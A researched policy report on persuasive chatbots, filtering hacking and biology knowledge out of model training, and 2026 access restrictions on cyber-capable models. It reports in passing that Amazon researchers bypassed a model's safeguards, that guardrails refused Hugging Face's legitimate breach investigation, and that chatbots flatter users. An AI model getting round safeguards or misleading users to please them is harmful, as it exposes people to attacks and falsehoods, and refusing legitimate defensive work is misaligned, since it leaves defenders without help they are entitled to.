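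All of these experiments recruited people from online survey platforms and assigned them a conversation. They measure the effect on people who talk to the AI, but can't show who would choose to start such a conversation. The total effect on the public depends equally on both.

A firm believer has little reason to look for a chatbot that will argue against the belief. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) call getting people to engage "a substantial challenge". In an experiment they ran after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, 32 recruits quit the debunking conversation, compared with three who quit a conversation about cats and dogs, which had half as many people assigned to it.

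Once a conversation has started, though, people seem fairly willing to hear the other side, so the harder problem for debunkers is probably getting people to start. In the experiments that included conversations both for and against conspiracy theories, people were no more likely to drop out of the debunking conversations than the promoting ones. Hackenburg's participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but continued for seven on average.

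Debunking is also harder soon after an event, when few facts are public, while a promoter willing to invent evidence can start right away. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran their Trump experiment, and a second one after the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, within days of each event. Debunking lowered people's belief in their own theory by about seven points compared with an unrelated chat. That was a larger drop than a list of known facts produced, but only about half of what GPT-5.2 achieved with older theories. In 34 conversations after Kirk's death, the model wrongly told people that he had not been murdered.

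Debunkers don't always need a conversation. In *Just the Facts*, a single message tailored to the person's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. Such a message could appear as a reply under a social media post, where it would also reach people who never asked for it. Rand said in The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026) that debunking bots are "coming soon to X and Facebook". Promoters can post replies too. None of the experiments tested how well a single message promotes a conspiracy theory, but Hackenburg found that single AI-written political messages persuaded people, though less than a dialogue did.

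Curious people are probably the most easily drawn into the opposite kind of conversation, and they are close to the group these experiments studied. They might ask an ordinary chatbot whether a rumor is true, and the answer depends on how the developer has set up the chatbot. For a test that NPR published in August, journalists asked popular chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, which is worrying because people see them without choosing to consult an AI.

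So everyday use of mainstream chatbots may currently favor accurate beliefs, an effect that a laboratory test with equal numbers on each side would miss. In the same interview, Rand cautions that chatbots also tend to please their users, and that somebody may have told a chatbot not to be accurate. A user might not notice the inaccuracy. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when its style was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

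People who choose to talk to a chatbot may also respond differently from people whom researchers assign to one. Across the four experiments in which a model argued each side, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model pushed, while frequent AI users moved less. The laboratory figures could therefore be too high or too low for real users. Nobody in these experiments started out as a firm skeptic, so they don't show whether AI can persuade the people whom someone promoting a conspiracy theory would most need to convert.

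By a rough calculation, whichever side had more conversations using standard GPT-4o would shift more belief in total. With the accuracy instruction, a promoter would need about 2.4 conversations to match the effect of one debunking conversation. The real ratio of promoting to debunking conversations is unknown. Researchers could start to estimate it by offering people a choice between a chatbot that challenges their theory and one that agrees with it, then counting how many choose each one and return the next day.

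## Training a model without attack material

Anyone who runs a chatbot can delete an instruction to be accurate, but a developer who publishes a model's weights can try to separate the harmful skill from the useful one earlier, by leaving the harmful material out of training. This also tests the shared-skill link, because if attack and defense depend on one inseparable skill, a model that loses the ability to attack must also get worse at defense.

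Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried training Kimi K3.1 Pro without attack material. It announced the model in late October 2026 and published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

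### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the late phase in which a model practices tasks and learns from feedback. With more post-training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks among the practice exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

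Moonshot then compared the released model with a version built the same way but without the removal. Both models had to write working exploits for real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with standard defenses switched on. For each flaw, they got the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

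| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Removing the attack material lowered the result from 90.5% to 81%, a drop of 9.5 points. The result was still higher than K3's 33.3% because of everything else that changed since K3. Without the removal, the new training would have added 57.2 points, so the removal took away about a sixth of the gain.

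Even that may be too precise. The last column is inferred, but all four scores exactly fit a test with 21 tasks, and no smaller number fits. If the test had 21 tasks, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks, and two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. If the two results are treated as independent, the true effect could be anything from a gain of about 11 points to a loss of about 30. A test with 42 tasks would also fit, and a gap of four tasks would still be weak evidence. In either case, the rise from K3 is much too large to be chance.

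Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, warns against reading 81% as the share of all programs that Kimi could break into. The tasks were prepared in advance, the hint pointed the model toward the flaw, and the model had no strict time limit.

### What happened to coding and defense

K3.1 Pro remained strong at ordinary coding. Moonshot AI reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark and got 67%, the highest score it had recorded for any model at the time, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from K3's 55.95%.

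These figures compare the released model with K3 and with rivals, so they don't show how much the removal lowered its coding scores. For example, the extra training could have added eight points on the long projects and the removal could have taken away three. Measuring the effect would require coding scores for the version without the removal, but accounts of the release give only that version's exploit score.

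There is even less evidence about defense, because the reported comparison covers writing exploits, not patching flaws or checking whether a patch works. Exploit scores predicted repair skill poorly in the paired tests, so they can't be used to estimate it here. Moonshot has both versions and could test them on repair tasks. If repair scores fell as much as exploit scores, that would support the view that offensive and defensive skills are inseparable. If only exploit scores fell, developers would have an inexpensive way to favor defenders.

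K3.1 Pro also began as K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. The result therefore tests removing attack material late in training, which is probably a weaker form of the method than excluding it from the start.

### Does hacking skill follow from coding skill?

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had faced the same question in August with GLM-5.3, whose weights it held back for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company set out to build a better coding agent, and the model gained more exploit skills than intended. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets in building an exploit, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

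Z.ai had trained the model for part of this hacking ability, so it didn't emerge from coding alone. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company let the model practice cyber tasks to get better at finding vulnerabilities. The account of unintended skills also reports that Z.ai added data and exercises that rewarded finding flaws. Z.ai apparently didn't plan for the model to go from finding flaws to exploiting them, but that is a much smaller step than going from building websites to breaking into them. GLM-5.3 is good evidence that practice in one security skill improves another, but we can't infer much from it about a model that has practiced only ordinary programming.

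Moonshot's account is better evidence for the stronger claim, since the exploit score rose by nearly 48 points even with the security exercises taken out. But it isn't clean evidence either, because some of the rise could come from security material that the filter missed. The filter probably missed a lot, since bug reports, code reviews and the debugging exercises that Moonshot deliberately kept all teach a reader where programs go wrong.

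Kimi K3 suggests that a model can have strong general ability but be much weaker at exploiting software flaws. It tied with GLM-5.3 at 60 points on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability and has nearly four times as many parameters. Yet in Z.ai's tests it scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench, 22 points below GLM-5.3. NIST, the US standards agency, also measured 32% for K3. Practice on security tasks is the obvious candidate to explain the gap, although the two models differ in many other ways. In a joint test by the US and UK AI institutes in July, K3 failed to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, ran it on an average of 20.

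The Decoder connects K3's weak results to an allegation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If that is true, K3 may have learned to code from a model whose safeguards kept it from demonstrating many exploits. K3 would then have picked up Fable's coding skill but missed much of its hacking skill.

General coding ability most likely gives a model much of its hacking skill, and deliberate practice adds a good deal more. A developer can leave out the practice, but it can't withhold the general ability without making the model worse at coding, which is what most of the developer's customers pay for.

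### Filtering biology

Filtering has worked better for biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch and filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training text for some of them. The models trained on the filtered text did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about that material, but did about as well as the others on tests of unrelated abilities.

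The removal was also fairly durable. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training on the missing subject as models with earlier safeguards added after training. Somebody with enough patience and enough of the right material could presumably still teach them the subject. The filtered models could also use the missing information when a researcher supplied it with the question, so a filtered model with a search tool can answer more questions on the subject than its test score implies.

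Other filters have been less effective. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) screened out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This lowered the model's accuracy on tests of that knowledge by about a third of the distance to random guessing, while useful abilities held up. The effect of filtering evidently depends on what the filter catches as well as on the subject.

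Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. For the same loss of medical skill, removing individual words and parts of words from the training data damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents. The method also became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. All of their models were small by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in larger ones.

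Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, is more cautious. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes removing dangerous capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge as "an active research question rather than an established solution".

### Why biology may be easier to remove

This "specialized knowledge" probably explains much of the difference. Some hazardous biology depends on a fairly small body of specialist facts that scientists established by experiment, and a model that has never read them can't work them out by reasoning. A software flaw, by contrast, is in the code itself. Moonshot's test gave the model the source code, so a model that reads code well had most of what it needed, even without the material Moonshot had removed. The filtered biology models recovered for a similar reason when researchers supplied the missing text.

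An imperfect filter can work much better against tasks that need several facts together than against tasks that can be done in several ways. Suppose it removes each piece of knowledge independently with a probability of 70%. If a task needs three particular facts and the model can't derive any of them, all three survive 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If a task can be done in any of three ways, each depending on one piece of knowledge, at least one way survives 65.7% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Hazardous biology is often closer to the first kind of task and exploiting software to the second, though troubleshooting an experiment draws on general laboratory skill and some exploits depend on obscure facts about one system.

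The comparison between the two fields is still unfair. *Deep Ignorance* filtered from the beginning, while Moonshot started with a trained model. Kimi is about 400 times larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a larger model may need fewer examples to pick up a skill. The biology models also answered questions, while Kimi had to carry out a task. A multiple-choice test mostly measures recall, which is what filtering removes. Somebody would have to filter both subjects out of the same model from the start to learn how much of the difference is due to the subject.

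### The cost to specialists

Filtering attack material out of the training data withholds that knowledge from every user, including the vaccine developers, toxicologists and public health laboratories that study many of the same organisms and toxins. A filtered model may also be poor at safety review, since it could fail to flag dangerous requests on subjects missing from its training data.

Specialists can restore some of what filtering removes by giving the model the papers they need. They usually know which papers those are and can tell when the model's answer is wrong, so filtering should hinder them less than untrained people. For the same reason, it offers much less protection against a state program.

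Software defenders are in a worse position because many of them aren't experts. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers can train open-weight models further to suit their needs. A hospital's two-person IT department will probably use the model as it comes. Saxe is writing about restricting access, but the argument applies equally to removing training data. The argument would be weaker if the removed skill were hard to restore, and Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard that is for K3.1 Pro.

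The AI company Hugging Face has already been refused this kind of help. Axios reports that guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests when it was investigating a breach involving OpenAI's models, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. A developer can lift guardrails for users it has checked, because the knowledge is still in the model. If the knowledge has been removed, those users need a different model. Moonshot could offer them its unfiltered version on its own servers, so that defenders would lose little.

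Removing attack material from K3.1 Pro's training seems to have made little difference to anyone so far. An attacker who wants the lost skill can use DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own exploit test. Moonshot can say that it didn't set a new record for open models on that test. If the test had 21 tasks, the removal left K3.1 Pro one task behind DeepSeek's model instead of one ahead.

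## Restricting strong cyber models while open models caught up, 2026

A developer that can't remove a hazardous skill from a model can still limit who uses the model. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and the US government all limited access to models that were good at hacking, while the models anyone could download kept improving.

### From April to October

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
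|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations that Anthropic chose |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone (Fable 5, with strong safeguards); a few Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, after a US order |
| Mid-June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone, as open weights |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| July 1 | Fable 5 | Everyone again |
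| August 10 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Defenders that OpenAI had vetted |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners, with the weights due two weeks later |
| October 6 | Mythos 5.1 and other Claude models | Successful applicants in three tiers |

At first, Anthropic chose the users itself, giving Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's partners. It predicted at the time that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who were not committed to using them safely. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to develop safeguards that would let it release equally capable models.

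In June, Anthropic released a Mythos-like model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, passed certain cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of answering them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered even foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everybody. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according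 to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the letter at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so most of what the public knows about the reasons for the order comes from Anthropic.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. If the result is right, this bypass added almost no risk, though officials may have been more worried about what the next one would let users do.

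Within about a week of the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as open weights. Two security companies found that it matched leading US models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Hackers were soon discussing it on Russian-language forums. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malware in circulation still weren't very good, because attackers weren't skilled enough with the tools to do what they wanted.

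*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the US government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It then lifted the controls altogether on June 30. At that point, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad. The order was aimed at foreign adversaries, but it kept the model from American defenders for two weeks and from foreign defenders for longer. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Mythos 5, but anyone in the world could download it during those weeks.

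Under the Commerce Department's conditions for lifting the restrictions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The department can reimpose the restrictions, a power that some European lawmakers called a "kill switch". Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. Axios could not establish what, if anything, had changed about access by foreign nationals (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

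OpenAI also restricted its models. At the US government's request, it initially released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. In August, it warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra, and it postponed the release. Days later, it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders that reached only the lower "High" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

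By late September, OpenAI had released Astra to the public after all, as GPT-6 Astra, and confirmed that it met the Critical threshold. The public could now use a model with a higher hacking rating than the one OpenAI had reserved for vetted defenders, but the two models had different safeguards. Anthropic does the same with Fable and Mythos. The public gets the strongest model with its cyber skills mostly blocked, and vetted users have some of the blocks removed.

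While Z.ai tested GLM-5.3, it let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. But according to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged in a post on X that it would have no control over how people used the weights once they were public.

### The rules in December

By December Anthropic had the most detailed published rules. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, and each includes the company's strongest models, up to Mythos 5.2.

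| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
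| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual must show government identification. A red team, which attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses, needs background checks on its members and outside evidence of its work, such as an accreditation or published credit for finding a vulnerability. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, and can withdraw access at its discretion. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. From December 15, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant logins and no longer allows long-lived access keys.

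Red Team reviews were running late because of high demand. A defender who waits two weeks for approval loses all of a two-week head start.

In a test of multi-stage attacks that Todd reports, the public model refused at the first prompt every time. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 trials, while Red Team Access blocked none and completed 34, as many as the model completed without safeguards. The jump between OpenAI's August tiers was similar. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in the Daybreak Red tier, answered 95% of requests for advanced cyber work. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, answered 2%, and the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%.

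These tests consist of offensive requests, which the lower tiers aren't meant to allow, so the results don't show that those tiers are nearly worthless. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for secure code review, malware analysis and checking patches. Neither company's figures show how often the model refuses such work, although those refusals would hurt most defenders more than a block on exploit chains.

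Since August, Anthropic has also used a Mythos model to run Claude Security scans for business customers, who receive the findings and suggested patches but can't instruct the model to do anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when a user can steer the model directly. Claude Security suits an organization with few security staff better than the upper tiers do, since it requires no red team or prompting expertise. The customer still has to review and install the patches.

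These restrictions give Anthropic and OpenAI a good deal of power over a competitive industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A security firm that waits months for approval may lose customers to one approved earlier, even if both are equally trustworthy.

### Vetted access for biology

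Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs biologists to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, while the public version of the model, Fable 5.2, limits risky work in biology. The page gives no admission criteria or user limits for biologists, so outsiders can't compare how strict the two programs are.

The public version's safeguards only slightly reduced its performance on science in general. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The loss in performance could easily be far larger for a virologist, because the safeguards target a small part of science and the test covers much more.

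Vetting serves different purposes in cybersecurity and biology. Software defenders can use a few months of exclusive access to fix flaws, so a wider release then does less damage. Biology offers few comparable fixes, and even Moderna's record-breaking vaccine took 342 days. Vetted access to biology models is therefore more a standing restriction than a head start for defenders, and it remains useful for as long as attackers lack a substitute.

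That could be a long time for general-purpose models, because developers of open-weight models can filter hazardous biology out of training data more successfully than they can filter out hacking skill. It is already too late for many specialized design tools, which are open and have no safeguards. Those tools mostly help people trained to use them, so vetting probably holds back novices more than experts.

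### How far open models trail

Restrictions on a closed model lose much of their value when an open one catches up. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks by matching each open model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counting the months between their releases. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

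The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, in skills such as cryptography and finding vulnerabilities. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when it was new, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test must be longer than the headline range.

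AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model may also stall because it can't keep a long task organized, rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Price may matter as much as the lag. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one Opus run, but more attempts help only if the model can sometimes get past the step where it usually stalls. Safeguards hardly interfered with testing either open model.

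None of these comparisons showed an open model matching a restricted one. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from February or earlier, before Mythos Preview, which was one of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would arrive between early August and early November, though AISI warns that its result doesn't predict this.

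Z.ai's own tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that by August open models were a good substitute for Mythos 5 for finding software flaws, but a much poorer one for exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming known flaws, just ahead of the 83.8% for Mythos 5, which had come out about two months earlier. At building exploits for well-protected software, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the joint US-UK test in July, Kimi K3 also fell far short of the best closed models on the hardest exploit tasks.

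### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model on the premise that withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get the same capability another way. A government agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, train a copy on the model's outputs, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival foreign model. A volunteer software maintainer or a small hospital usually can't do any of these.

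In the model, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey starts with assumed rates of 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which make the average waits about 13 and 17 months. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Commey then adds up how long each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. With those rates and a discount rate of 35% a year, attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access under restriction and defenders get 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. More generally, restriction gives an access advantage to whichever group finds substitutes faster, whether sophisticated attackers or defenders.

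This sounds like an argument for releasing everything, but Commey's model includes a third group. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money and would hardly ever find a substitute. The release of a model helps a group only to the extent that it would otherwise have gone without, so the comparison after one year looks like this:

| Group | Chance of having no substitute after a year |
|---|---|
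| Sophisticated attackers (rate 0.95) | 39% |
| Defenders (rate 0.70) | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers (rate near 0) | nearly 100% |

If the capability is equally useful to defenders, sophisticated attackers and opportunists, releasing it helps the average defender more than the average sophisticated attacker, and helps the average opportunist most. Whether society gains depends on how many opportunists there are and how much damage each can do. Baker's remarks suggest that many currently can't do much damage, but better models could enable them to do more.

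It is also an assumption that a capability is equally useful to attackers and defenders. In one of Commey's examples, sophisticated attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the capability. Releasing it then helps attackers slightly more than defenders (0.68 against 0.61), even though attackers needed it less.

Another drawback of open release, which controlled access avoids, is that nobody can recall the copies if it turns out badly. Commey treats this as a one-time loss. If that loss or the harm from casual misuse is large enough, controlled access remains the better policy however fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If the benefits of openness are large enough, release is better even when those attackers find substitutes slowly. Between those extremes, release becomes the better policy once the substitution rate passes a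 threshold.

Restricting a model is hardest to justify when the adversary already has an equivalent one. The restriction then doesn't limit that adversary and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, so it is justified only if it prevents casual misuse or irreversible harm. Anthropic's account of the June order describes such a situation, at least for the flaws in Amazon's report, which other available models could also find.

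### How long a head start has to be

A defender-first window, in which defenders get a model before the public does, seems to be a compromise between control and release. It gives defenders a head start only if they finish putting protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute.

Call the defenders' deployment rate m, the attackers' substitution rate s and the length of the window t, with rates per year and t in years. Commey's formula for the probability that the window works is

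[m/(m + s)] × (1 − exp(−(m + s)t)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. When both rates are constant, which side finishes first is independent of when it finishes, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

Suppose m is 2, so defenders need six months on average, and s is 2.2, so attackers need about five and a half. The probability that a window works is then about 0.42 for a six-month window and 0.07 for a two-week one. It can't exceed 0.48 for a window of any length, because attackers are slightly faster and would win more often even without a deadline.

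| Length of window (s = 2.2) | Defenders need six months on average (m = 2) | Defenders need three months on average (m = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Three months | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Six months | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| One year | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 0.48 | 0.65 |

In the first column, extending a six-month window to a year raises the probability by 0.05, while halving the time defenders need raises it by 0.20. Money for patching and testing would therefore help these defenders more than another six months of secrecy.

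Glasswing's public record suggests an m of 2 is too high for open-source software. By early November, maintainers had patched at most about 39% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by late May, which fits an m of around 1.1 or less. At 1.1, a six-month window has a 0.27 probability of working, and users would still have to install the patches. Partners who fixed their own code were probably faster, but fewer than half of those Anthropic surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

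A two-week hold like the one on GLM-5.3 looks nearly useless at the rates in the first column, but some defenders are much faster. For a company that typically needs two weeks, m is 26 and the hold works with a probability of 0.61. Short holds mostly help organizations that were already quick, and do little for those that run old software with few staff. The formula leaves out Z.ai's other reason for the hold, which was to test and strengthen the model's safety controls.

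The value of s needs even more caution. Setting it to 2.2 assumes a wait of five and a half months, the middle of the AI Security Institute's range. But the institute measures the time between the release dates of two models with similar test scores, which is not a substitution rate. A particular attacker might get an equivalent model much sooner, for example by theft, or much later, for lack of the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors for Kimi K3. An open model can also match a closed one at finding flaws but be a poor substitute for breaking into a network.

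Even if five and a half months were the right average, the formula would hold only if the waits varied in a specific way. A constant rate of 2.2 a year implies a 17% chance that attackers find a substitute in the first month. If the substitute always arrived after exactly five and a half months, the six-month window's probability of working would be 0.60 rather than 0.42. The formula also allows for defenders finishing almost immediately, which is unrealistic when the work has several stages that each take weeks. For such work, the true value of a two-week window could be zero.

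The formula describes one representative deployment, so a probability of 0.42 doesn't mean that 42% of the public is protected. It also leaves out fixes that don't work and selected users who leak the model.

### Which policy wins in simulations

Commey also compared four policies by their total effect on society, counting benefits, misuse and irreversible losses. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Under the defender-first policy, the developer gives selected defenders an early copy and later releases the weights with safeguards. Under the other two, the developer releases the weights immediately, with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions. Sophisticated users can remove default safeguards, though casual users often won't.

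With Commey's starting values, the defender-first policy narrowly beat immediate release with safeguards, and the best window lasted 1.72 years. That length isn't a recommendation, because Commey capped the window at two years and set s to a starting value of 0.95, at which attackers take more than a year on average.

Commey then varied 13 inputs over assumed ranges and calculated the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations. A second run used wider ranges.

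| Policy | Best in main run | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimally restricted | 6.8% | 10.6% |

In a third run, with narrower ranges, controlled access was the best policy less often, falling to 7.7% of cases, and minimally restricted weights fell to 0.5%. Controlled access was best about four times as often with wide ranges as with narrow ones, although the model's equations were the same. Supporters of open weights and of control could each choose defensible ranges that produce a result in their favor.

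These percentages are shares of the points in a space whose boundaries Commey chose, not probabilities that a policy is right. Of the 642 wins for the defender-first window in the main run, 118 were by a margin that Commey treats as a near tie.

The direction of the effects is more informative than the totals. Controlled access won 25.3% of the time in the quarter of the range where attackers found substitutes most slowly, and 12.9% where they found them fastest. Casual misuse made a much bigger difference. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time where misuse was lowest and 38.2% where it was highest. In this model, the number of unskilled people who would misuse the capability matters more than whether China or organized crime will get it anyway, though public arguments about open weights tend to focus on the latter.

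The results also depend on Commey's assumption that open release has larger everyday benefits than controlled access, such as privacy, competition and local control. Commey varies the size of this advantage but never reverses it. Controlled access won 31.5% of the time when the advantage was smallest and 6.5% when it was largest. Someone who assumed that monitored access was better for ordinary users would get different results from the same equations.

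### Three positions on who should get the models

Anthropic and OpenAI require stronger safeguards and security for models that cross a defined capability threshold. This approach is practical because a developer can test a model's capability before release, but not how fast a foreign agency would find a substitute. The company can also commit to a threshold in advance, when it has less reason to bend the rule for a popular product.

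But a threshold alone doesn't determine who should have access. Commey points out that two equally capable models may call for different policies if one has good substitutes and the other has none. Developers also keep much discretion over how to respond when a model crosses a threshold. When Astra crossed the Critical threshold, OpenAI delayed its release, added safeguards and then released it broadly. That may have been the right decision, but only if the safeguards were good enough, which is harder for outsiders to judge than a test score.

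Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models should be judged by their marginal risk. In Commey's summary of the argument, a model's risk should be measured against its substitutes, and easy customization and weak monitoring create both the harms and the benefits. Hugging Face saw those benefits after its breach in July. Commercial models refused to help, so the company used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events without sending the evidence to outside providers. It still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted self-hosted model in reserve.

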